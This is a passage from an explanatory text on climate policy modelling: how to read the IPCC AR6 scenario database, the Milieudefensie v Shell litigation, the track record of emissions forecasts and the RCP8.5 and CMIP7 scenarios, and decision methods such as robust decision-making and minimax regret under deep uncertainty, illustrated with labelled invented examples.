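| Cheapest split with a transfer of 135 | 6 | 3 | 45 (2.25%) | 225 (2.25%) | 270 |

In the cheapest split, the poor region gives up ten times as large a share of its income as the rich one. An equal split of the cuts narrows the gap but costs 33.75 more in total, because the rich region has to make expensive cuts while cheaper ones remain available in the poor region. Keeping the cheapest split and transferring 135 from the rich region to the poor one avoids that extra cost and leaves each region paying 2.25 percent of its income. Governments could arrange the transfer through permit trading. If they required the rich region to cut 5.25 units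 and the poor region 3.75, the rich region would buy 2.25 units of cuts from the poor one at a price of 60 each, for a total of 135.

Emissions are identical in all three rows, so the choice depends on who pays, as it does with the return of carbon-tax revenue, and on whether the transfer would really happen. Dietz and colleagues call the political and economic feasibility of such payments highly uncertain. If the rich region won't pay, the third row is not a real option, and a government that cares about poverty might reasonably prefer the wasteful equal split to the cheaper one.

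Most published pathways don't settle who should pay for emission cuts. Among the AR6 scenarios with immediate, globally coordinated action, 70 include transfers of emission permits and 435 don't. Riahi and colleagues warn readers to separate where the cuts happen from who pays for them. A pathway in which India cuts steeply may only show that cutting is cheap there, but a reader who sees only the regional emissions could easily mistake it for evidence that India should bear the cost.

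### What the AR6 database contains

Policymakers usually read summaries of hundreds of pathways rather than individual ones. The IPCC draws these summaries from a database. For AR6, modelling teams submitted 3,131 scenarios, of which 2,266 covered the whole world. The IPCC checked whether these matched recent history and contained the basic figures, and 1,686 passed. Of those, 1,202 had enough detail to estimate warming, and 97 limited warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot.

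Teams volunteered these scenarios, and nobody designed the collection as a sample of possible futures. More than 50 families of models contributed, but very unevenly, with REMIND supplying the most scenarios. Nappo reports that around 90 percent of the scenarios assume SSP2, the "middle of the road" version of five standard stories about population, incomes and politics. SSP2 assumes slightly more than 9 billion people in 2100, whereas the United Nations' median projection in 2019 was nearly 11 billion. Few of the scenarios would help a government test whether its plan could survive a century of regional conflict.

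The number of scenarios each team submits affects the medians in IPCC summaries. If three teams with different models each submit one scenario that reaches the same goal, with emissions cuts of 30, 45 and 60 percent by 2030, the median cut is 45 percent. If the first team instead submits five versions of its scenario, all with a 30 percent cut, the median falls to 30 percent, even though nothing about the climate or the economy has changed.

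The median summarizes the collection, so it can't show what is likely or best. Riahi and colleagues caution that uncorrected statistics from the database can mislead, and that a large number of scenarios of one type does not make that type more probable. Nappo goes further, arguing that neither the average scenario nor the middle half of the range has any probabilistic meaning. That seems right for this collection, although the IPCC could reduce the unevenness by commissioning a balanced set. The statistics are still useful. If hundreds of pathways reach a goal with very different amounts of solar power but all of them nearly eliminate unfiltered coal, a government has some reason to treat the coal result as firmer than the solar one.

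### The peak before 2025

The most quoted result from the database may be the one about when emissions must peak. The AR6 summary for policymakers stated that in pathways limiting warming to 1.5 °C, global greenhouse gas emissions "are projected to peak between 2020 and at the latest before 2025". This describes the 97 pathways that meet the goal, although it sounds like a forecast when taken out of context. Emissions kept rising in hundreds of other pathways.

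Riahi and colleagues state in a footnote that every one of these 1.5 °C pathways assumes immediate action, which they define as policies adopted between 2020 and, at the latest, before 2025. An immediate peak in emissions is therefore to be expected, and treating 2025 as a deadline calculated by the models is also a misreading, though a subtler one.

Nappo defends the finding by arguing that many teams with somewhat different models explored a wide range of pathways, including ones with long delays, and none reached the goal with a later peak. This argument is partly supported by the database, which includes 451 scenarios that delay coordinated action until 2030 or beyond. Riahi and colleagues also conclude that merely following the pledges countries made before the 2021 summit until 2030 would put 1.5 °C without a large overshoot out of reach. But in the two main groups of scenarios, action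 starts either before 2025 or from 2030 onwards, so they provide good evidence that waiting until 2030 is too late and rather little evidence about starting in 2026 or 2027.

Carbon dioxide emissions have since stayed roughly level. Figures from Forster and colleagues imply an average of about 43 Gt a year over 2021–2025, with 42 Gt in 2025. Once statisticians have counted methane and the other gases, they may date the peak in greenhouse gas emissions to around this time. That would do little to keep warming within 1.5 °C, because the pathways also have CO2 emissions falling to 48 percent below 2019 levels by 2030. The date of the peak is a poor summary of a carbon budget, and reaching the peak does not increase the remaining budget.

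### The scenarios that nobody submitted

Sometimes a model cannot meet a strict goal, so its team has no pathway to submit. The submitted pathways tend to come from models with optimistic assumptions. Nappo calls this a well-documented selection bias and cites a 2010 study by the economists Massimo Tavoni and Richard Tol.

Invented costs, in percent of world income, show how the bias can distort an average.

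| Model | Cost of 2 °C | Cost of 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | No solution |
| Fourth | 6 | No solution |
| Average of reported costs | 3 | 3.5 |

In the two models that can meet the stricter goal, it costs 2 percentage points more than the looser one. The other two models cannot meet it at any price they can represent. The average costs of the two goals differ by only half a point because the average for the stricter goal leaves out the models that failed. Comparing the goals within each model and counting the failures avoids this error. The same caution applies to the costs published by Riahi and colleagues, who give losses in 2050 of 1.3 to 2.7 percent of world output for 2 °C and 2.6 to 4.2 percent for 1.5 °C, before counting the climate damage avoided.

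AR6 tried to correct for optimism by scoring each Paris-compatible scenario for feasibility, based on how its speed of change compared with past changes. If, say, the fastest sustained fall in coal power in any large country had been 5 percent a year, a scenario that needed 10 percent everywhere would get a worse score. Riahi and colleagues report that the pathways face economic and institutional difficulties more than technological or geophysical ones, and that the difficulties are greatest for emerging economies in the short to medium term.

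That last result points to a problem with least-cost modelling, which may assign cuts to a poor region because they are cheap there, even though its government is among those least able to carry them out. Feasibility scores help reveal this problem, but scoring a finished scenario does not change how much each region has to cut. A low score means that something would be unprecedented, but it does not give a probability of failure. A government can respond by trying to make the change easier, for instance by training inspectors or lending money to utilities.

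### Running forward from current policies

A model can also start from existing government policies. AR6 includes runs that assume the policies in place at the end of 2020 continue. Riahi and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions in these runs are 54–61 Gt of CO2 equivalent a year in 2030, and that median warming reaches 2.2 to 3.5 °C by 2100.

Comparing the forward and backward runs is often more useful than using either alone. Pathways to 1.5 °C typically have emissions of 21–36 Gt in 2030, which leaves a gap of 18–40 Gt between current policy and the goal. For 2 °C, 2030 emissions are 30–49 Gt and the gap is 5–31 Gt. A minister can ask colleagues which measures would close that gap. The forward run shows how much existing laws already contribute, and the backward run provides the emissions level needed to judge whether that is enough.

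Forward runs are still projections. They depend on assumptions about what happens to policy after current measures expire, and they go out of date as soon as a government passes or repeals a law. They are also scarce. Of the 1,686 vetted scenarios, 59 follow current national policies and 160 follow national pledges, while 1,085 assume globally coordinated action, either immediate or delayed. Readers who want to know where the world is heading are therefore using a collection built mainly to show how it could change course.

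### Testing a model that is not meant to predict

*Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation* (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021) reviews six methods for judging how good these models are. Evaluators can run a model over a past period, compare its early years with recent observations, or check whether it reproduces broad regularities in historical data. They can also compare it with simpler or more complex models, run several models on the same task, or vary the inputs to see which ones most affect the results.

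Testing least-cost models against the past shows surprisingly little about whether they are right, though it sounds like the most convincing of these tests. In one study that Wilson and colleagues cite, several combinations of settings could broadly reproduce past energy use in transport, so a good fit did not show which combination was right. In others, modellers revised their assumptions to reduce the mismatch with history, which is a sensible way to improve a model but means that the improved fit is no longer an independent test. A bad fit is also hard to interpret, because these models are designed to find the cheapest path given perfect knowledge of the next hundred years, and history did not follow such a path.

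Comparing models avoids this difficulty, but the models may agree only because they were developed from the same earlier models and share assumptions. Varying the inputs is perhaps the most helpful method for policymakers. If a pathway depends on cheap carbon removal, rerunning the model without it will reveal that dependence within days, so they don't have to wait until 2050 to find out.

Wilson and colleagues propose that evaluation should make models more appropriate to the question, easier to interpret, more credible to users and more relevant to decisions. They say explicitly that it does not make the models better at predicting the future. This is close to Parker's view that a model needs to be adequate for a purpose, and it has the same drawback, because a model can meet all four criteria and still produce no figure that a sceptic would have to accept. *Exploring the possibility space*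 (Keppo, Butnar and colleagues, 2021) lists the interpretation and use of results among six prominent criticisms of the models, alongside technical matters such as how the models represent capital markets.

### Milieudefensie v Shell

In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to reduce its emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The claimants, led by the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie, had relied on IPCC and International Energy Agency (IEA) pathways in which global emissions fall by about that much. The order included Scope 3 emissions, which for Shell come mostly from customers burning the fuel it sells.

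The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to help limit dangerous climate change, and it accepted the broad consensus behind the global 45 percent cut. But it held that this figure is an average and does not determine how much a particular company must cut, because some sectors and countries must cut more than others. The court also observed that Shell sells no coal, and that if it supplied gas to a customer who had been burning coal, its own emissions would rise while global emissions might fall.

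The two-region example supports the court. The regions together emit 20 units and cut 9, or 45 percent, but in the cheapest split the poor region cuts 60 percent and the rich one 30 percent. Applying the average to both gives the equal split, which costs more. The claimants replied that no agreement exists on how to divide the cuts among companies, so applying the average to all of them is the obvious way to reach the total. This is defensible as a fairness principle, but it doesn't follow from the pathways.

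The court then looked for a reduction percentage specific to oil and gas. The figures presented to it ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas, and some referred to production while others referred to combustion. The figures also changed between editions of the same scenario. Oil fell by 35 percent by 2030 in the 2021 edition of the IEA's net-zero scenario, but by 28 percent in the 2023 edition. Both parties had also criticised the integrated assessment models. The court concluded that it could not turn such figures into a binding standard for one company.

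Part of the spread reflected disagreement about who should bear the burden. A report from the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, divided the 1.5 °C budget according to countries' capacity to manage the transition. The wealthiest producers would cut oil and gas output by 74 percent by 2030, the middle group by 28 percent and the poorest by 14 percent. Better models would not reconcile these figures with a least-cost pathway, which minimises total cost rather than dividing cuts by capacity. The court accepted that rich countries must move faster but found the principle too general to yield a percentage for Shell.

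Dietz and colleagues think the court required too much agreement. Every pathway in evidence, including those from Shell's experts, showed a reduction, so the court could have treated the bottom of the range as a minimum. The Dutch Supreme Court did this in the earlier Urgenda case, when it set the Dutch government's obligation for 2020 at 25 percent, the bottom of a range of 25 to 40 percent. The suggestion is a good answer to the objection that experts disagree, but a weaker answer to the objection about averages, because a figure for the whole oil sector is still an average over companies with different products and customers. Dietz and colleagues also concede that sector pathways rest on fewer models than global ones.

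They also propose requiring a company to make every cut that costs less per tonne than the carbon price in a representative pathway. In the two-region example, each region would make all cuts that cost less than 60, and they would arrive at 6 and 3 without anyone setting a percentage. This rule therefore answers the objection about averages. But the price is uncertain as well. In the 230 AR6 scenarios that Dietz and colleagues use, which keep warming below 2 °C in 2100, the middle half of prices for 2030 runs from $46 to $197 a tonne. A court that found 28.5 to 51.7 percent too wide might find this range too wide as well, and it would also have to find out what Shell's cuts cost.

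The Hague Court of Appeal had another reason for refusing the Scope 3 order, which would have applied even if there had been agreement on a percentage reduction. About two-thirds of Shell's reported Scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas that other companies produced and Shell resold. Shell could have complied by giving up some of that trade, but the court was not persuaded that total emissions would fall if another trader took it over.

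Other courts have had similar difficulties. A 2026 commentary from the London School of Economics describes a pattern in which courts accept that a company has a duty to cut emissions but struggle to specify how much and how fast. Germany's Federal Court of Justice stopped at an earlier step in the reasoning. In a case against BMW and Mercedes, it held that it lacked the institutional competence to set carbon budgets for individual companies.

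Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it in May 2026. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) reports that both sides filed their last written submissions on 17 July, with an advisory opinion expected by the end of 2026 and a ruling in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allows for a ruling as late as the third quarter. The Supreme Court is reviewing whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their reasoning adequately, and will take no new evidence (Insurance Journal, 2026). Better sector pathways therefore cannot help either side in this appeal. They could matter in a second case, filed in April 2026, in which Milieudefensie demands that Shell stop drilling new oil and gas fields and cut its emissions in steps between 2030 and 2050.

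## Forecasting emissions: methods, record and proper uses

A harbour authority cannot use a pathway worked back from a temperature goal to decide how much warming to prepare for, because the world may not follow that pathway. The authority needs a forecast, which requires estimating what governments, companies and eight billion people will do over several decades. Forecasters' record on such estimates is not good.

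### Splitting emissions into four factors

Most forecasts start from an equation that carries the name of the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The equation is true by definition, since everything on the right cancels except the CO2. Today, in round figures, 8 billion people have an average income of $15,000, each dollar takes 5 megajoules of energy, and each megajoule releases 65 grams of CO2. That makes 39 Gt a year. The forecaster must predict how fast each factor will change. The yearly growth rates in this example are invented.

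| | Central forecast | Every rate half a point higher | Every rate half a point lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | +0.7% | +1.2% | +0.2% |
| Income per person | +1.6% | +2.1% | +1.1% |
| Energy per dollar | −1.5% | −1.0% | −2.0% |
| CO2 per unit of energy | −0.5% | 0% | −1.0% |
| Emissions after 30 years | 42 Gt | 77 Gt | 23 Gt |

An error of half a percentage point in a single rate changes the 30-year result by about 16 percent. Four such errors in the same direction nearly double or nearly halve the result, but usually some of them cancel. If the errors are independent and each is typically half a point, the combined error is typically one point a year, which gives a range of about 31 to 57 Gt. That range still extends from a fall of a fifth to a rise of almost half.

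Forecasters estimate the growth rates in several ways. They can extrapolate from a statistical model fitted to each country's past, or run an integrated assessment model forward under current policies. They can also sample, running a model thousands of times with inputs drawn from ranges, often set by experts, so that the results form a probability distribution. Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute, built 10,000 equally probable futures from experts' estimates of growth in population, income and emissions intensity.

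In *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024), Sarofim, Smith and colleagues point out that the choice of method strongly affects the forecast. The median RFF future has emissions of 17 Gt in 2100. A statistical forecast by Liu and Raftery has a median almost twice as high, though the level that emissions have a 5 percent chance of exceeding is nearly the same in both. One likely reason is that RFF told its experts to include their views on future policy. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by treating four policy futures separately, so their results are hard to compare with either forecast.

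### The record

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that were made between 1950 and 1980. Most were too high. Actual use was roughly 100 exajoules, at the bottom of the range of forecasts that government reviewers had collected in the late 1970s. The forecasters had not foreseen how much more efficiently the economy would use energy after the oil shocks, and they had made their ranges too narrow.

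Later emissions forecasts were too low rather than too high. Global CO2 emissions grew by about 1 percent a year in the 1990s and by more than 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. Raupach and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the later rate was faster than in the most fossil-intensive scenarios the IPCC had published in 2000. In the decade to 2011, emissions rose by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Growth then slowed, and for the past decade emissions have been well below RCP8.5, the highest of the four "representative concentration pathways" that climate modellers adopted around 2010, and closest to RCP4.5, a medium path.

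Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2021) used Kaya's factors to find out why emissions undershot the IPCC's baseline scenarios between 2005 and 2017. The main reason was that income per person grew more slowly than the scenarios assumed. They also found that the baselines contained more coal for the years to 2040 than the International Energy Agency expected. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that income per person in 2100 is 10 to 25 percent lower in the newest set of scenarios than in the previous one.

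Forecasters' worst error may have been on the cost of solar power. Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall during the 2010s. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a solar system becomes 23 percent cheaper at the average projected rate and 80 percent cheaper at the actual rate. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reports that solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago (summary reproduced in the Desdemona Despair blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

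In each of these errors, forecasters assumed that a recent trend would continue. Those in the 1970s extended the post-war boom in energy use, those in the late 1990s extended a decade of slow growth, and those around 2010 extended rapid growth in coal use. Today's forecasters could be doing the same with flat emissions and cheap solar panels.

### The dispute over probabilities

A forecaster with this record might prefer to publish scenarios and let others judge how likely each one is, as the IPCC did in 2000. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, from a team led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, contained 40 scenarios built on four storylines, and the team refused to call any of them more likely than the rest. Using those scenarios, the IPCC projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

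The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely the top of such a range is, and that they will make up their own odds if the experts don't provide them. Readers can get very different odds from the same range, none of them from the IPCC. A reader who treats every temperature between 1.4 and 5.8 °C as equally likely gets a 30 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C, while one who assumes that the middle is most likely and that the odds fall away evenly on both sides gets 17 percent. Within months, Wigley and Raper published a 90 percent range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C in *Science*, treating the scenarios as equally likely.

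Nakicenovic and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made. They feared that asking experts to put odds on those choices would hide the uncertainty behind spurious precision.

Each position makes sense for a different user. If all governments were deciding together how much to emit, odds on emissions would be odds on their own decision. A harbour authority can only prepare, and to decide how big a wall to build, it needs either some view of the odds or a rule for choosing without them.

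The evidence favours Schneider on what users would do, and some of it was in Nakicenovic's own 2000 report. The IPCC had published six scenarios in 1992 and recommended that researchers use the full range. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, recounts that the 2000 report noted many researchers had used just one of the six, IS92a, as their baseline.

### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

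The scenario RCP8.5 is named after its radiative forcing in 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that human activity traps in the climate system. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3 °C for the resulting warming by the last two decades of the century.

The designers took RCP8.5 from roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. As with the AR6 database, its rank among the scenarios didn't mean it had a 10 percent chance of coming true. But some researchers labelled it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing more about climate change. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading scenario designer, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome.

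Critics of RCP8.5 objected mainly to its assumptions about coal. Two researchers calculated in 2017 that the scenario needed a five-fold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered exceptionally unlikely. Defenders answered that RCP8.5 still matched the total CO2 emitted so far. That was a weak defence of its later decades, since a scenario can match past emissions and still be wrong about how much coal people will burn in 2080.

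A better defence is that forcing depends on more than emissions. Forests and oceans may absorb less CO2 as they warm, and wetlands may release more methane. In a toy example, three equally likely emissions paths would produce forcing of 4, 5 and 7 with average natural feedbacks, and the feedbacks are equally likely to subtract 1, add nothing or add 2. No path reaches 8.5 with average feedbacks, but one of the nine combinations, the highest path with the strongest feedbacks, reaches 9.

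Sarofim and colleagues did this on a large scale, running each of the 10,000 RFF futures through a simple climate model with 1,001 different settings, all consistent with past observations. This gave about ten million outcomes. Emissions in 2100 exceeded those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, in 0.03 percent of the futures. Forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre in 0.53 percent of the outcomes, about 18 times as often.

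| Chance that forcing exceeds | In 2100 | In 2150 | In 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 watts per square metre | 25% | 37% | 43% |
| 7.0 watts per square metre | 7.2% | 22% | 32% |
| 8.5 watts per square metre | 0.53% | 6.9% | 20% |

They conclude that an 8.5-watt scenario is very unlikely this century but still useful. Researchers who estimate damage at each level of warming need model runs that get that hot, and a run that gets there in 2100 can stand in for a world that gets there in 2150. They acknowledge that their probabilities deserve some caution. The emissions projections rest on expert opinion, which is least reliable for extreme outcomes. The climate model leaves out thawing permafrost, which could push forcing higher.

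The estimated probabilities of warming have also changed quickly. A comparable study about 15 years earlier put median warming as high as 5.1 °C, compared with 2.8 °C in the new study. Sarofim and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the high-end estimates to lower expected emissions, due to technology and policy. This can be read as good news about the climate or as a warning that such probabilities can soon become outdated.

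### The scenarios for CMIP7

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises the climate-model runs that IPCC reports draw on. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) sets out seven new scenarios for the project's seventh phase. It drops SSP5-8.5 as implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. The new scenarios give warming of 1.6 to 3.3 °C in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the old set. The top of the range has come down for the first time in four generations of scenarios.

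The High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments roll back their climate policies. Its designers state that it is not business as usual. The Medium scenario freezes policies as they stood in 2025 and leaves out pledges that no policy supports. The designers do not call the Medium scenario the most likely one either.

They also decline to give probabilities, because they say the necessary judgements are not widely shared. This formally adopts the position of Nakicenovic's side. But they define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible, and they expect High to be less likely than the scenarios in the middle. These are still judgements of probability, and readers who want numbers must again supply their own.

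Sarofim and colleagues had urged CMIP to keep an 8.5-watt scenario. The designers didn't, but they addressed part of the concern in another way. In earlier rounds, the models were given CO2 concentrations set in advance. Most of the new runs start from emissions and let each model calculate how much CO2 stays in the air, so concentrations can rise further if forests and oceans absorb less. The runs also continue to at least 2150, by which time the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C, according to Hausfather. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, has the opposite concern and doubts that even the new high scenario is plausible. *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026) starts from the long decline in carbon per unit of energy, which began around 1900 without any climate policy.

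None of the seven scenarios explicitly addresses who should cut emissions or who suffers from the warming. The designers explain that climate models respond to global emissions totals, and much less consistently to each region's share. That is a sound reason to leave these questions out of a climate experiment, but the omission means that even a perfect forecast of which scenario the world will follow would not show a government which people would be worse off.

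### Presidents and newspapers

In May 2025 a White House executive order listed RCP8.5 among examples of how the previous administration had used science in a highly misleading way. It correctly noted that scientists had warned that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". But it said federal agencies had used RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is what a high scenario is for. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), went further, accusing agencies of relying on the scenario to justify policies that hamper the energy industry. Even Pielke (2025), in *What is a “Worst Case” Climate Scenario?*, found that the order's description of RCP8.5 fell short of the gold standard in the order's own title.

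A year later, after the CMIP7 paper came out, President Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it neither runs models nor owns the scenarios. The post also treated a scenario as a failed forecast. In September 2026 a *New York Times* opinion article on the other side of the argument made a similar mistake, calling the CMIP7 scenarios a new round of "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected that climate scientists had issued no such forecasts. He is right about the terminology, and his objection also applies to Trump's post.

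### Warming under current policies

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from November, puts warming under current policies at 2.7 °C in 2100. UNEP's October figure is 2.8 °C, or 2.6 °C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Pielke (2026), in *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, found a lower median warming among the published scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy projections.

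| Estimate | What it assumes | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker | Current policies | 2.7 °C (2.2–3.4) |
| UNEP | Current policies | 2.8 °C |
| CMIP7 Medium scenario | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 2.9 °C |
| Sarofim and colleagues | Experts' expectations, including future policy | 2.8 °C (1.7–4.2) |
| Pielke | Scenarios that fit recent trends | 2.1 °C, with no central estimate above 3 °C |

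The top three rows are projections, while the row from Sarofim and colleagues is a forecast. Its range is wider partly because it allows for governments changing their policies. The close agreement among the top three rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data. UNEP has also usually quoted the level that warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below, which is higher than the median.

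A change of a tenth of a degree in projected warming from one year to the next is weak evidence of a change in policy. Climate Action Tracker raised its projection from 2.6 to 2.7 °C mostly because of updated data and refined projection methods. UNEP's projection fell from 3.1 to 2.8 °C in 2025, but 0.1 °C of that drop came from changes in method, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

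### Decisions that need an emissions forecast

Coastal defence is the clearest case. The city in the earlier example should build the higher sea wall if the chance of a flood over the lower one is above 20 percent. Suppose for simplicity that the flood comes only if forcing exceeds 7 watts per square metre. The chance of that is 7 percent by 2100 and 22 percent by 2150, so the city should build the lower wall if it has to last until 2100 and the higher one if it has to last until 2150. The forecast settles the choice in this example, but a real city would also have to translate global forcing into local water levels, which regional climate models do imperfectly.

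Planning for the worst case can waste money, although it would be simpler. Sarofim and colleagues warn that relying on pessimistic forecasts can lead to oversized walls and to people abandoning homes unnecessarily. For adaptation, they suggest that a scenario with a 25 percent chance, in which radiative forcing reaches 6 watts per square metre in 2100, might be more suitable than one with a 0.5 percent chance.

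Bank supervisors, by contrast, want to know whether a bank would survive a bad future, so the most likely path is of little use to them. In 2021 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to work through three 30-year scenarios. The one without new climate policy reached 3.3 °C of warming because the Bank had brought forward damage that would otherwise arrive after 2050. An exercise like this can reveal weak spots without any probabilities, but deciding how much capital a bank must hold against the losses requires them. European insurers, for instance, must be able to survive a loss so large that it has a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in any year. Applying a rule like that to climate risk would require estimating the probability of extreme outcomes, where emissions forecasts are weakest.

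Governments also need projections to measure how far their pledges fall short of their goals. UNEP measures this gap for 2035, assuming that countries carry out their pledges in full, including those that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. In 2026 it put the gap at 6 Gt of CO2 equivalent for staying below 2 °C and 16 Gt for returning to 1.5 °C after the smallest overshoot still possible. The 1.5 °C gap would have been 25 Gt against the pathway UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. A minister who compared the two years' headline figures could easily mistake this change of pathway for progress in cutting emissions.

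## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be agreed

A forecast could settle the city's choice of sea wall because everyone accepted its probabilities. Suppose instead that the city's engineers put the chance of a flood over the lower wall at 25 percent, the treasury puts it at 10 percent, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The higher wall is worth building only if the chance is above 20 percent, so the engineers want the higher wall and the treasury wants the lower one. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty and Policy*, calls this kind of situation deep uncertainty, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, how likely the possible conditions are, or which consequences matter most.

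Analysts usually forecast first and then look for the best action given the forecast. Under deep uncertainty, they can instead start with the available actions and search for the futures in which each one fails. The engineers might find that the lower wall fails only if the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres. The two departments can then debate that one condition instead of the whole future climate.

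### Exploratory modelling

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) gave this use of models its name. Exploratory modelling means using computational experiments to reason about systems with significant uncertainty. Steve Bankes, who worked at the American research institute RAND, had set out the idea a year earlier in a note for the US Army, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992).

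In the note, Bankes describes an imaginary combat simulator. Its builders keep adding detail to make it realistic, until it has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. They can then run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results. The project collapses, and work begins on its successor. Bankes remarks that the story would hardly change if the problem were global warming. The builders' mistake was to treat the simulator as a predictive model, which experiments can validate, when no experiment could validate it.

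In exploratory modelling, a run shows what a set of assumptions implies. The analyst makes many runs with different assumptions, and often with different models, and looks for conclusions that hold across them. If a $10 million sea wall prevents at least $12 million of damage in every run, the city can build it without settling which run is right. Bankes holds that the real result of such a study is the argument for a policy, and that the computer's output has no meaning for policy outside that argument. He also advises analysts to start with simple models and add detail only where it affects the choice. Analysts cannot examine every plausible model, so the strength of the argument depends on which ones they select.

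### The steps of robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND turned this idea into a procedure called robust decision-making, and in 1996 applied an early version to greenhouse gas cuts. A robust policy gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. An invented example can illustrate the procedure's five steps.

1. **Frame the choice.** A government is considering a slow pathway, which relies on removing carbon from the air later, and a fast one. It counts a pathway as failing if the cost of cutting emissions and the climate damage together exceed 10 percent of national income.
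2. **Run many futures.** Analysts test both pathways in 1,000 futures, which differ in how strongly the climate warms and how much carbon removal costs.
3. **Find the conditions of failure.** The slow pathway fails in 200 futures. A search algorithm finds that 180 of these are among the 220 futures in which removal costs more than $300 a tonne and warming exceeds 0.5 °C per 1,000 Gt of CO2.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The fast pathway never fails, but it costs more than the slow one in most of the futures where the slow one succeeds.
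5. **Revise the options.** The analysts design a flexible pathway, which starts slowly and tightens if agreed signals appear, such as removal still costing more than $300 a tonne in 2032. They then repeat the earlier steps with all three pathways.

The rule from the third step is simple enough for a minister to remember. It covers 90 percent of the failures, and the slow pathway fails in 82 percent of the futures that fit it. But these percentages depend on which futures the analysts chose to run, so, as with the AR6 database, they are not probabilities.

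### A regret table

To compare the three pathways, the government can calculate how much it would regret each one. The regret of an option in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that future:

regret of option c in future s = loss(c, s) − smallest loss of any option in s

The minimax-regret rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes it as a way to find an action that works uniformly well when the decision-maker has no credible probabilities.

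The table gives losses as a percentage of national income, with the regret in brackets. The mild future has weak warming and cheap carbon removal, while the severe one has strong warming and expensive removal.

| Pathway | Mild future | Middling future | Severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 (0) | 6 (0) | 15 (6) | 6 |
| Fast | 7 (5) | 8 (2) | 9 (0) | 5 |
| Flexible | 4 (2) | 6 (0) | 10 (1) | 2 |

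The government chooses the flexible pathway without anyone having to supply a probability. Other rules that avoid probabilities give different answers. The maximin rule ranks each option only by its worst result, so it selects the fast pathway, whose largest loss is 9. A government that counted how often each pathway came first would choose the slow one, which is best or equal best in two of the three futures.

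The flexible pathway's loss of 10 in the severe future depends on the government tightening policy when the signals appear. If the government ignored them, and the flexible pathway lost 15 as the slow pathway does, its largest regret would rise to 6 and the fast pathway would become the better choice. A government with a record of postponing promised tax rises should perhaps assume a loss closer to 15.

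The answer also depends on which futures are in the table. Without the severe future, the slow pathway has no regret, and the rule selects it. Suppose the analysts instead add an extreme future in which the slow pathway loses 30, the fast one 12 and the flexible one 20. The largest regrets become 18 for the slow pathway, 5 for the fast one and 8 for the flexible one, so the rule selects the fast pathway.

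### Rice farming in the Mekong delta

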